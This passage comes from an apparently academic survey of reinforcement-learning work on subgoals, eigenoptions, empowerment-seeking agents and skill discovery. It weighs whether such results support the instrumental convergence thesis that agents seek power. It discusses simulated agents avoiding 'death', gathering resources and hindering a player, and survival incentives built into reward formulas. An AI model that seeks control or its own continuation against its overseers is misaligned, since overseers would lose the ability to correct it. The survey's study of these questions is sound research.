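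Şimşek and Barto then tested whether such subgoals help with many goals. Their agent learned 100 tasks in the same world, each with a randomly chosen goal state. It learned much faster with options that led to peaks of betweenness than with single actions alone. Options with random subgoals sometimes helped, but much less. The result held in the two rooms, in a grid with a shortcut and in a world with objects.

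### A taxi and its passenger

Many of the same researchers used Taxi, a world that Dietterich introduced in 2000. It is a 5 × 5 grid with some internal walls and four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to another. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put the passenger down. A state consists of the taxi's cell (25 options), the passenger's location (the four marked squares or inside the taxi, so 5 options) and the destination (4 options), which gives 500 states.

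Şimşek and Barto counted 72 access states in this world. In 32 of them, the taxi has just reached the passenger or picked the passenger up. The other 40 are at two cells in the gaps between the walls, which work like doorways. Over 100 runs, 78% of the relative novelty algorithm's subgoals involved reaching or picking up the passenger and only 4% were gaps, even though gaps make up more than half of the access states. Most of the rest were one step away from a passenger subgoal. With L-Cut, 93.2% were passenger subgoals and 4.3% were gaps.

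The likely reason is that picking up the passenger changes every state that follows. Being in a cell with the passenger on board is a new state, even if the taxi has just driven over that cell. The taxi also can't return to the states in which the passenger was waiting, whereas it can drive straight back through a gap. When states describe the world in full, picking something up can therefore be a much stronger bottleneck than a doorway.

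Picking up the passenger nevertheless reduces the taxi's POWER, if we again suppose that rewards are uniformly random, every action succeeds and the agent is far-sighted. Before the pick-up, the taxi can end up in any of 51 states: 25 with the passenger waiting, 25 with the passenger on board, and one with the passenger delivered. Its POWER is 51/52, or 0.981. After the pick-up, only 26 of these end states remain and its POWER is 26/27, or 0.963. So picking up the passenger is optimal for slightly more than half of these reward functions even though it reduces POWER, much like taking a key that the agent can never put down.

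The passenger isn't much of a resource either. Having the passenger on board makes delivery quicker to reach but doesn't help the taxi get anywhere else. Şimşek and Barto mention a better example, which is that building a tool can be an access state if the tool makes new activities possible, but they didn't test a world with tools.

### Light switches and winning moves

Şimşek and Barto also used a simulated playroom, where an agent with an eye, a hand and a movable marker can operate a light switch, a ball, a bell and a music button. The music button works only when the light is on. If the bell rings while the music is playing, a toy monkey starts making frightened sounds and stops only when the music is turned off.

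The graph of this world has six clusters, one for each combination of the light (on or off) with the music and monkey (music off, music on with a calm monkey, or music on with a frightened monkey). Betweenness is highest where neighbouring clusters meet, so the resulting skills change the state of the light, the music or the monkey.

The light comes close to being a resource. It stays on when the agent turns to something else, and the agent needs it to use the music button. But the agent can switch the light back on whenever it is off, so having it on adds almost no POWER for a far-sighted agent.

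Tic-tac-toe differs because no player can take back a move. Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that end in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The board with the highest betweenness gave the agent two ways to create a fork, a position with two threats to win, only one of which the opponent can block. Nine other boards where betweenness peaked also let the agent create a fork immediately. They built a single option from these ten boards, and it improved the agent's learning.

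Of these subgoals, a fork looks most like power in the everyday sense, because it keeps two ways to win open against an opponent who is trying to block them. But the weights had already made winning the agent's goal, so the result shows only that forks are useful for winning, which is just one of the goals an agent might have on a tic-tac-toe board.

### Clusters at several scales

Most of these algorithms search for individual states. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, instead divided the graph into clusters and created a skill for moving from each cluster to each of its neighbours. They looked for divisions with high modularity, defined as

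Σ (eᵢ − ρaᵢ²)

Here eᵢ is the share of all links that lie inside cluster i, and aᵢ is the share with at least one end in it. The formula gives a higher score to clusters with many internal links and few links to the outside. A small ρ, such as the 0.05 that Evans and Şimşek used, favours larger clusters. Their algorithm starts with one cluster per state and merges clusters step by step. Each stage of merging produces one level of skills, and skills at higher levels use those from the level below.

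In a world of several rooms, one level had a cluster for each room, and the levels below had smaller clusters inside rooms. The skills therefore covered short moves within a room as well as trips through doorways. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the player moves discs between three poles, skills at the top level moved the largest disc to a different pole. In Taxi, for a given destination, three of the four top-level clusters each had the passenger waiting at a different square, and the fourth had the passenger on board or delivered. This level had only three skills, each of which drove to the passenger and made the pick-up. Skills for crossing between the left and right sides of the grid appeared one level down.

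So three methods, using novelty, local cuts and clusters, all gave more prominence to picking up the passenger than to passing through a gap. This agreement is good evidence about the structure of Taxi, but weaker evidence about worlds in general, since Taxi has one object and one task that depends on it.

Evans and Şimşek averaged learning results over 40 runs. Their agent clearly learned faster than agents with other graph-based options in five of six worlds. In the sixth, the Towers of Hanoi, no set of options did much better than single actions. In a two-floor office building with 2,537 states, their agent learned much faster than the rest, and some of the others learned nothing.

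### Far corners and the graph Laplacian

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for directions across the graph instead of bottlenecks. Their method uses the graph Laplacian, the matrix

L = D − A

The matrix A has a 1 wherever two states are neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. D has each state's number of neighbours on its diagonal. An eigenvector e assigns each state a number so that multiplying e by L only rescales it, giving Le = λe. The eigenvalue λ is small when the numbers change little between neighbouring states.

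In the earlier five-cell world, a door d lies between cells a1 and a2 on one side and b1 and b2 on the other. The second eigenvector, in the order a1, a2, d, b1, b2, is (1, 1, 0, −1, −1). Multiplying a cell's value by its number of neighbours and subtracting the neighbours' values gives 2 × 1 − (1 + 0) = 1 at a1 and 4 × 0 − (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) = 0 at d. This calculation leaves every entry unchanged, so λ is 1.

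Machado and colleagues turn each eigenvector into a private reward, which for a move from state s to state s′ is

r(s, s′) = e[s′] − e[s]

An agent in b1 earns a reward of 1 for stepping to the door and another 1 for stepping on to a1. It can't earn any more after that, so the option stops. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing it gives a second option that runs from room a to room b. Both eigenoptions go through the door, but neither stops there. On the same graph, betweenness would make the door the only subgoal.

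The other eigenvectors produce different subgoals:

| Eigenvalue | Eigenvector (a1, a2, d, b1, b2) | Where the two options stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | No options, because no move earns a reward |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) | Room a; room b |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) | a1; a2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) | b1; b2 |
| 5 | (1, 1, −4, 1, 1) | Any room cell; the door |

Machado and colleagues use the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues first, so in this world an option that stops at the door comes last. (Their experiments used a rescaled Laplacian, which has the same second eigenvector here but gives the last three equal eigenvalues.)

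The results in larger worlds were similar. In an open 10 × 10 room, the first options led to places such as corners, and in an I-shaped maze they led along the corridors. In a four-room world, the first options took the agent to particular rooms, and one stopped in the top right corner. No option stopped at the entrance to a doorway until the fifth.

Machado and colleagues also tried the idea on Atari games, using the console's memory as the state. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one option scored 28 points even though the method never used the score. But that option was one of 1,024 they examined for the game, and they call their Atari evidence anecdotal.

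### Which options help an agent explore

Machado and colleagues compared options for exploration by measuring diffusion time, the average number of steps an agent takes to get between two randomly chosen states if it picks among its actions and options at random. The first few eigenoptions increased diffusion time, but with enough of them the agent explored much faster than with single actions alone. Options that led only to doorways slowed exploration in the four-room world.

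An agent with doorway options keeps returning to the doorways. Suppose it chooses at random among four single moves and two doorway options. It makes a single move two times in three, so the chance of ten single moves in a row is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. It therefore rarely reaches a corner far from any doorway. Eigenoptions avoid this problem because they lead to many different places and last for different lengths of time.

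Machado and colleagues then trained agents to go from one corner of each world to the opposite one. Eigenoptions usually helped, and 64 options gave the best results, but using only a few could again slow learning.

Evans and Şimşek's office experiment appears to contradict these results, because the agent with eigenoptions was one of those that learned nothing. It too had 64 options, from the first 32 eigenvectors and their reversals. But the office had thousands of states, and the first eigenvectors mostly describe the large-scale layout of a graph. They may have provided too few options for moving within rooms, whereas the clusters covered both scales. Both sets of results fit Machado and colleagues' explanation that exploration requires options of different lengths that are available in many places. On this explanation, whether an option stops at a bottleneck matters less.

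Planning is different, because a planner can consider an option without carrying it out. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Solway and colleagues asked which set of options is best for a given collection of tasks. Machado and colleagues summarise the answer as the set that minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts an agent needs to find the best policy for a task. Bottlenecks do well by such standards because the shortest routes between states often pass through them. Solway and colleagues also ran four experiments, which suggested that people discover efficient hierarchies without being told to.

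Across tasks, Solway and colleagues' measure averages how quickly an agent finds the best policy, while POWER averages how much reward that policy earns. For a far-sighted agent, a doorway improves the speed of finding the best policy much more than the reward the policy earns.

Some options do lasting harm. Klissarov and colleagues cite a 2008 paper by Jong and colleagues as evidence that badly matched options can cause extremely poor exploration. If an agent may use only its options and not single actions, the options can also make the best policy impossible. In 2004, Şimşek and Barto weighted a false subgoal 100 times as heavily as a missed one, because an agent keeps going to a useless subgoal until it learns that there is nothing to gain there.

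### Options that extend the agent's reach

*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) designs options for exploration by reducing cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. The method finds the states with the largest and smallest values in the second eigenvector, which are far apart in the graph, and adds options that connect them. It then recalculates the eigenvector with these options included and repeats, whereas eigenoptions all come from the original graph.

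In the five-cell world, the method could connect a1 to b1 with options that bypass the door instead of making it a destination. If we treat these options as an ordinary link, the second-smallest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 3 − √2, or about 1.59. This eigenvalue, the algebraic connectivity, is higher for graphs that are harder to split in two. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that adding such a pair of options lowers an upper bound on the expected cover time, provided the second-smallest eigenvalue isn't repeated.

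These calculations need the whole graph, which an agent in a large world doesn't have. Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, built on a method that discovers options in cycles. The agent explores, approximates the eigenvectors from its experience, uses them to create options, and explores further with those options. In worlds with different layouts, they found that an agent using this method covered the states very effectively and learned the task faster, even counting the time spent discovering options. Machado (2025), in *Representation-driven Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, presents the same cycle as a general framework for option discovery, in which each round improves both the options and the agent's representation of the world.

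### Routes around penalties

Plain eigenoptions ignore the task's rewards, so they may lead an agent straight through a dangerous area. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a way to take rewards into account. They used the default representation, which describes how two states are connected by

Z(s, s′) = Σ P(τ) · exp(r(τ)/λ)

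The sum is over all paths τ from s to s′. P(τ) is the probability of taking that path under a fixed default policy, and r(τ) is the total reward along it. Here λ is a setting that controls how strongly rewards count, not an eigenvalue. Paths with large penalties contribute very little to Z, so states on either side of a penalised area count as far apart even if they are close on the map.

In four grid worlds, an ordinary step had a reward of −1 and a step onto a red tile −20, so one red tile reduced a path's contribution as much as 20 ordinary steps. The leading eigenvectors clearly reflected the positions of the red tiles, unlike eigenvectors based only on movement. When Tse and colleagues created options from the eigenvectors that reflected the tiles, the agent took the penalties into account as it explored and earned more reward than with ordinary eigenoptions. They also proved that both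 methods have the same eigenvectors if all states have the same negative reward.

In 2008, Şimşek and Barto had found a related effect with betweenness in an open grid where the penalty for moving from a dark square was 100 times that for moving from a light one. Betweenness peaked at gaps in the dark areas, which worked like doorways although there were no walls. Methods based only on which states were connected couldn't find these gaps. An agent with no extra penalty for dark squares would have no reason to use them, so a bottleneck can depend on the agent's penalties as well as on where it can go.

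### The three questions applied to these subgoals

The subgoals from these experiments differ in whether they lie on the way to many goals, keep options open or gain a resource:

| Subgoal | On the way to many goals? | Keeps options open? | Gains a resource? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | Yes | Barely, for a far-sighted agent | No |
| Passenger on board | About half of possible end states | No, it rules some out | Only for delivery |
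| Light on | Yes, if they involve changing the music | Barely, since the agent can always switch it on | Yes |
| Fork in tic-tac-toe | Only to wins | Yes, against an opponent | Yes, for winning |
| Far corner | No | No | No |

The evidence is best for the first question, whether the same subgoals help with many goals. Şimşek and Barto's 100 tasks with random goals test this directly, and the comparison with random subgoals rules out the explanation that any options would have done as well. This supports the claim that some intermediate goals are widely useful, at least for learning quickly, but not the claim that they bring power, since doorways and light switches mostly save time.

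In Machado and colleagues' open room, an agent in a corner can be in only three different cells after one step, compared with four from the middle. Few shortest paths pass through the corner, and there is nothing there to collect. Options that end in corners can still help an agent explore, because they take it across the room. An option can therefore be useful even if its subgoal has no instrumental value, so its usefulness is poor evidence that agents have a reason to seek that subgoal.

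None of these experiments offers much support for the claim that agents will pursue power unprompted, because nearly all of them used told subgoals. Diverse density is the closest to an exception, since it uses the agent's own successes at a task, but using the only doorway in a maze doesn't show a preference for it. The playroom's subgoals are also told, even though its light is a real resource. Betweenness picked out changes to the light because they connect two clusters of states, and switching the light off connects them just as switching it on does.

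## Experiments with agents built to seek empowerment

Researchers have built agents whose only task is to reach states of high empowerment, from which the next few actions could lead to many different outcomes. In simulations, such agents have balanced poles, built staircases and fetched keys, although their objective did not include any of these things.

Seeking empowerment is different from learning a set of distinguishable skills, although both methods use mutual information. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. An agent that seeks empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because from the peak it could go down any of many trails. It maximizes what the paper calls potential empowerment, the most information that its behaviour could carry about its future state. An agent that learns skills maximizes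 effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of skills does carry, and this gives it no reason to climb. It starts wherever the experimenter puts it and learns to go down different trails, so that an observer can tell from its final position which skill it was using.

### Computing empowerment exactly

If the outcome of every action is predictable, a program can compute n-step empowerment by trying every sequence of n actions and counting the different end states. If outcomes are uncertain, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which searches for the probabilities of choosing each sequence that make the outcome most informative about which sequence was chosen. It starts by giving every sequence the same probability. It then gives each sequence a score d, which is higher the more the sequence's outcomes differ from those expected under the current probabilities. It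 multiplies each sequence's probability by e^d, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and repeats the scoring and updating until the result hardly changes.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give an example that shows why the search matters. In it, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, its choice carries only about 0.08 bits of information about the result, because the result is nearly always the same. The first round of the algorithm multiplies the probability of the unusual action by 100 and that of each other action by 100/99. After rescaling, the unusual action has probability 1/2 and the other 99 share the rest. The mutual information is now 1 bit, the correct value for an agent that can choose between two outcomes.

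To act, the agent usually computes the empowerment of each state it could reach with its next action, then takes the action that leads to the highest value. The computation required grows quickly with the horizon n, because an agent with five actions has 3,125 possible sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten.

### Mazes, boxes and a taxi

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) reported the first tests, which computed the empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze without moving an agent through it. With a five-step horizon, an agent could reach 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. With a ten-step horizon, the most empowered cells tended to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore find places that are central to the whole maze, at least if the maze is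 similar throughout.

Klyubin and colleagues then placed a box in an open grid and varied whether the agent could push it and whether the agent's sensors registered its position. With five steps, the number of outcomes the agent could distinguish was approximately:

| | Box can't move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors ignore the box | 58 to 61 | 61 everywhere |
| Sensors register the box | 58 to 61 | 61 to 221 |

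A fixed box blocks the agent's movement, so empowerment is slightly lower near it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, standing next to it has no advantage. So whether a pushable box attracts an empowerment-seeking agent depends on what the designer counts as part of the state.

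Klyubin and colleagues justified the measure with an argument much like the one Omohundro later made about AI drives. They observed that people and even states strive for money, power and control, and suggested that an agent with no better idea of what to do should do the same. They also pointed out that an agent eaten by a predator would have zero empowerment, because all its actions would have the same effect from then on, but they didn't test this prediction.

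Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for the Taxi world and found that it was high in the centre of the grid and low in the corners. A waiting passenger raised it at the passenger's square and up to two steps away, because picking up the passenger was one more thing the taxi could do. These are the same subgoals the graph methods found. But the pick-up also lowers POWER for a far-sighted agent, and a three-step horizon is too short to capture most of that loss.

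### Poles, bicycles and handstands

Jung and colleagues also let agents act, starting with one that controlled a pole attached to a motor. The pole started out hanging straight down, and the motor was too weak to lift it in one movement, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Each time it chose an action, the agent compared 125 three-step sequences from each state it could move to. It swung the pole up and kept it balanced for the rest of a 20-second run. It behaved almost the same way as a controller that Jung and colleagues had explicitly programmed to raise the pole as fast as possible.

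The upright position has high empowerment because a pole there can easily fall either way. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) attributes the same result for a pole on a moving cart to gravity, which helps an upright pole reach a wider range of later states. Its agent did about as well as one rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright. Other researchers have repeated the pendulum result with different methods. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), the agent didn't know the physics in advance and still swung the pole up reliably. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), agents using three versions of empowerment took about 13, 10 and 10 seconds to raise the pole.

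Jung and colleagues' second agent rode a simulated bicycle. If the bicycle leaned more than 12 degrees, it fell, and the agent's actions no longer had any effect. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and in many of the cases where it failed, no rider could have prevented the fall. A third agent controlled a two-part gymnast that hung from a bar and could bend only at the hips. Using five-step empowerment, it swung up into a handstand and stayed there.

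These results depended on the researchers' choices as well as on the empowerment formula. The gymnast had a ready-made balancing action that worked only close to the handstand. Jung and colleagues also set the horizon by looking for the shortest one that achieved the desired effect, and they had to add artificial noise to the physics. Without noise, each action leads to a slightly different position, so every state has the maximum empowerment, while too much noise makes the effects of different actions hard to tell apart. The researchers found suitable settings for each problem by trial and error.

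The choice of problems matters too, because in all three the engineer wants a position that also has many options. In their 2013 introduction to the subject, Salge and colleagues warn that an empowerment-seeking agent won't seek a goal state that has low empowerment. For example, if an engineer wanted the pole to hang still, the agent would do the opposite.

### Staircases and bridges in a block world

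Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, let agents rebuild their surroundings. In a three-dimensional world like Minecraft's, an agent could move, pick up a block of earth, put it down or destroy it, and could carry one block at a time. It had 12 actions and looked 15 steps ahead, which gives about 15 quadrillion possible sequences, so it sampled 1,000 of them at random and counted the different locations where they ended. The agent had an exact model of how the world worked, so it didn't have to learn what blocks do.

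The first experiment compared three bodies in a world three blocks wide, three deep and eight high, with earth filling the lowest five layers. After 1,000 turns, the results typically looked like this:

- An agent that could climb one block at a time had dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- A flying agent had dug out the middle of the world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
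- An agent that could neither climb nor fly had usually stayed where it started.

The agent that couldn't climb shows a weakness of the measure. If it dug down, it could never come back up, so it didn't dig. But the places below still counted towards its empowerment, because it could reach any one of them once. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed alternative, sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent can return.

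In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and an agent that touched it could never move again. Within the first 50 turns, the agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It never touched the lava. The agent needed no penalty for death, because a dead agent can reach only one location. Each step in building the bridge also raised empowerment immediately. Carrying a block increased the number of locations the agent could reach within 15 steps, and placing the block increased it further.

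In a third experiment, lava spread across the ground from one corner. The agents mostly ignored it until about turn 10, when it began to cut off places they could have reached. They then survived in different ways. One built an island, another dug tunnels, and a third stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The worlds were identical at the start, so the differences came only from the random sampling.

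The staircases and bridges are resources, since they stay in place and make more of the world reachable. Salge and colleagues point out that a second agent with a similar body could use the first one's staircase, but would gain nothing from the first agent's walk to the middle of a maze. The objective counted only locations, so the agents collected blocks only as a means of making more locations reachable.

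### Keys, lava and a predator seen through pixels

Listing every state becomes impossible when the agent's input is an image. A black-and-white picture of 20 × 20 pixels alone has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a lower bound that neural networks can learn:

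I(a; s′ | s) ≥ H(a | s) + E[log q(a | s, s′)]

Here a is a sequence of actions that leads from state s to state s′. H(a | s) is the uncertainty about which sequence the agent will choose. The network q, called the decoder, predicts the sequence from its start and end states. The more accurate the prediction, the closer the last term is to zero.

Suppose the agent chooses evenly among four sequences, so that H is 2 bits. If each sequence leads to a different state, a perfect decoder gives the right sequence a probability of 1, and the bound is 2 + log₂ 1 = 2 bits. A half-trained decoder that gives the right sequence a probability of 1/2 produces an estimate of only 1 bit, which is too low. But if two of the sequences lead to one state and two to another, no decoder can do better than 1/2, and 1 bit is correct. A low estimate can therefore mean either that the agent has little control or that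 the decoder is poor.

Mohamed and Rezende alternated between training the decoder on the agent's past experience and adjusting the choice of sequences to favour those the decoder could identify. They also trained another network to output a state's empowerment directly. In worlds with no more than 400 states, they compared the results with exact values. The estimated and exact maps peaked in the same places, and in a two-room world their correlation rounded to 1.00.

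They then used a five-step horizon in worlds that change:

- In a world with a key and a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key. Once the agent had the key, the peak moved close to the door.
- In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall across the entrance to a corridor and survived behind it.
- In a simulation with a pursuing predator, the agent learned to escape. Capture moved it to a random place, so its actions no longer determined where it would be.

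Mohamed and Rezende map where empowerment is high but don't report how often an agent took the key. Ji and colleagues show an agent taking one. Their 5 × 5 grid has areas that the agent can't enter without a key, which lies at the top of a hallway. The agent started at the bottom, collected the key and went to the middle of the grid. It could also put the key back where it had found it, so having the key didn't permanently rule out any state.

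Both results come from small grids. Two papers from October 2026 try to extend the method. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) argues that some earlier estimators measure the control the current policy achieves, which can be far below the maximum. It estimates the maximum from recorded data. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) uses skill learning to estimate potential empowerment at larger scale. Its skills can react to what happens as they run, unlike Mohamed and Rezende's action sequences, which are fixed in advance.

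### How the horizon and the choice of state change the result

An agent in a small locked room can have as much empowerment as one in an open field if the horizon is one step and no wall is directly next to the agent. In a small maze, every cell has the same empowerment when the horizon is very long. The behaviour researchers report therefore comes from intermediate horizons.

Ji and colleagues show a milder version of this effect. In their measure, the discount rate γ determines how far ahead the agent looks on average, instead of a fixed number of steps. In an 8 × 8 grid with a wall and a narrow opening, γ = 0.5 gave high empowerment both at the opening and in the middle of each side. With γ = 0.95, only the opening stood out, because committing to go left or right from there greatly changes how soon the agent reaches other places. An empowerment-seeking agent would thus wait in the middle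 of a room or in a doorway depending on the γ its designer chose.

The choice of state variables can also keep an agent occupied with something useless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda published in 2026, gives the example of a switch with many settings. An empowerment-seeking agent might never leave it, because the switch offers many predictable outcomes. A switch with 1,024 settings gives 10 bits of control even if it is connected to nothing. The agenda suggests limiting agents' energy so that they can't use the switch forever. The block-world agents avoided this problem because the measure counted only their location. If it had included the position of every block, rearranging earth would have been valuable in itself, and the agents might have preferred other arrangements to a staircase.

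### Helpers, adversaries and groups

An agent can also act on someone else's empowerment. In 2016, Guckelsberger and colleagues designed a companion character for a dungeon game that tried to raise the player's empowerment as well as its own. In 2018, they made the character try to lower the player's empowerment instead, and it became an adversary. It adapted its attacks to new levels and new abilities without any change to the objective. Both studies were small and qualitative, but they show that the same calculation can produce help or harm, depending on the sign given to the player's empowerment.

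In *AvE* (2020), Du and colleagues tested an empowerment-based assistant with real people. An assistant usually has to infer what a person wants, and it can make things worse if it guesses wrong. This one instead tried to increase the person's empowerment. In one illustration, a robot judges that opening two more doors will give a person more options, whichever room they are heading for. The method didn't outperform an assistant that knew the person's goal, but it could help when the goal was hard to infer.

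Helping one person can harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies assistants around several people and uses a fall in a bystander's empowerment as a measure of lost agency. This fall can happen simply because the assistant's objective leaves the bystander out, even if the assistant isn't designed to harm anyone.

When every agent seeks its own empowerment, the outcome depends on the environment. Salge and colleagues' introduction describes earlier work in which, in some cases, one agent could gain empowerment only if another lost it, while in others selfish behaviour left all the agents with high empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to several agents at once, and reports characteristic forms of group organisation in two agents joined by a tendon and in a flock whose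 members align with their neighbours. So agents whose only objective is control don't always take it from others.

### People who favour useful ingredients

Human behaviour is a different kind of evidence, because nobody instructs people to maximise empowerment. In 2023, Brändle and colleagues analysed data from 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Players favoured combinations likely to produce objects they could use in further combinations. This preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, which suggests that players had relied on their knowledge of the real world.

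The result fits the idea that people value things for the options they provide. But the goal of the game is to discover objects, so an ingredient with many uses directly helps players achieve it. A stronger test would be whether players still collect such ingredients when they are trying to make a single object that doesn't need them.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) studied how children and adults investigate cause and effect. Both groups were sensitive to how controllable an outcome was and how much it could vary, the two features that raise empowerment. This is evidence about how people explore a device's possible effects, which is different from accumulating power.

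### Control as an objective and control as a means

The main behaviours in the agent experiments rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Behaviour | Evidence | Does the agent gain a resource? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying central | Maps by Klyubin and colleagues; an agent in Ji and colleagues' grid | No |
| Staying upright | Agents in several physical simulations | No |
| Avoiding death | Agents in Salge and colleagues' and Mohamed and Rezende's lava worlds | No |
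| Taking a key | A map by Mohamed and Rezende; an agent in Ji and colleagues' grid | Yes |
| Building paths | Agents in Salge and colleagues' block world | Yes |

The designers built these agents to seek control, so the experiments show what control looks like in a particular world. They don't show that an agent with some other goal would also seek control. For example, a chess program that never tries to prevent its own shutdown would be consistent with all of these results.

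A defender of the instrumental convergence thesis can reply that the agents survived, took a key and built bridges even though their objective measured only the number of outcomes they could reach. If keeping options open leads to the same behaviour in so many worlds, that behaviour is probably useful for many goals, since an agent that can reach more outcomes can satisfy more of the goals someone might give it. On this view, empowerment is a proxy for how useful a state is, and it doesn't require a list of goals. The block world supports this reply best, because the agents there gathered material that the objective did not reward them for holding.

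Ji and colleagues have proved a limited version of the reply. Suppose an agent in a world with finitely many states has learned a set of skills. It then receives a randomly drawn reward function and picks the skill that earns the most on average. If J is the average result over many reward functions, then

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

I is the mutual information between the skills and the future state, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each), so J is at least about half of I. More control therefore raises the guaranteed minimum success on unknown tasks, but the more empowered of two states may not be the better place to start.

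The proof assumes that each state's reward is independent of the others and that no state matters more than another in advance. If rewards instead vary smoothly across states, and the dial's 1,024 settings are physically almost identical, all the settings earn nearly the same reward, however many bits of control the dial provides. Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds empowerment can grow without limit while its benefit for such rewards stays arbitrarily small. They also construct finite worlds in which the rewards differ only in ways that the agent's skills can't affect, so high empowerment has no benefit.

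## Skills learned without a task reward, mostly in simulated robots

Researchers have trained simulated robots to learn distinguishable skills without a task or a reward from the environment. The early robots often learned to strike poses or make short movements. Later ones ran long distances and moved objects because researchers had changed the reward formula used in training.

### Guessing the skill from the state

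Most of these methods use the same training loop. At the start of an episode, the program draws a skill code z at random, such as a number from 1 to 30. The policy receives the code and acts until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the code from the states the agent visits. Training makes the discriminator more accurate and rewards the policy for reaching states where the discriminator gives the right code a high probability.

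Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave the best-known version of this reward:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of drawing code z, and q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives that code after seeing state s. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between skills and states. With 30 equally likely codes, the reward in bits is log₂(30q):

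| Probability given to the right code | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.91 bits |
| 1/2 | 3.91 bits |
| 1/30 (chance) | 0 bits |
| 1/100 | −1.74 bits |

The reward can never exceed 4.91 bits, however different the skills are. Suppose the first of thirty skills bends a robot's knee to 10 degrees, the second to 11, and so on up to 39. If the discriminator can measure the angle precisely, it will identify every skill, and each will earn the full 4.91 bits. Thirty skills that each made the robot run to a different place couldn't earn more, and would probably earn less, because this method gives the reward at every step and those skills would look alike at first.

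*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) explains that rescaling the states doesn't change the mutual information. The objective therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and training tends to find an easy one.

The agent's actions don't change the term −log p(z), but the term affects whether the agent has a reason to survive. Without it, the reward would be log q, which is never positive, so each extra step could only lower the total and the best policy would end the episode as soon as possible. With the term, the reward is at least zero if the discriminator does no worse than chance, so a longer episode can increase the total reward. Eysenbach and colleagues kept the term partly for this reason, and suggest removing it for tasks where the agent should finish quickly. Staying alive is therefore a subgoal that the designers supplied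 in these experiments, since it depends on a constant they chose.

### Reaching many places in grid worlds

An earlier method, *Variational Intrinsic Control* (VIC; Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016), used only the state where each skill ended. The paper tested 30 options in a grid world that pushed the agent in a random direction after one step in five. Each option learned to go to its own small area.

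This version was hard to train with neural networks, and it discouraged exploration. When the agent reached a new state, the discriminator had not yet learned to associate that state with any option. It usually predicted the wrong option, so the agent earned a low reward.

Gregor and colleagues' second version had no separate skill codes. Its second network was trained to infer the agent's actions from where the agent ended up. In a 25 × 25 world with four rooms, the agent learned to go straight through the doorways, and its 25-step runs ended almost evenly across the cells it could reach. It could reliably reach about 403 different end states. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) later showed that this version's reward is biased in worlds with random outcomes, so training settles on suboptimal solutions.

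Skills also reach more places if the agent can respond to what happens as it moves. In a noisy version of the same four-room world, an agent that saw its position along the way reached about 46 distinguishable end states, while one that saw only its start and end states reached about five.

### Poses, flips and short runs

Eysenbach and colleagues' DIAYN differs from VIC in three main ways. Its discriminator uses every state instead of only the last one, it always draws each code with equal probability, and it trains each skill to act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable. The randomness pushes skills apart, because a skill that stays close to the states another skill visits will sometimes enter them.

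Drawing each skill's code with equal probability prevents one form of option collapse. When Eysenbach and colleagues let the program learn how often to draw each code, it drew the codes for already distinct skills more often, and the other skills got too little practice to improve. The effective number of skills fell by a factor of ten.

In a simple grid world, the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills. The randomness adds a preference for short borders, since a skill near a border must avoid moves that would take it across. In a world of two rooms, this favours a border at the doorway, so that each skill wanders around one room and neither has the doorway as a subgoal.

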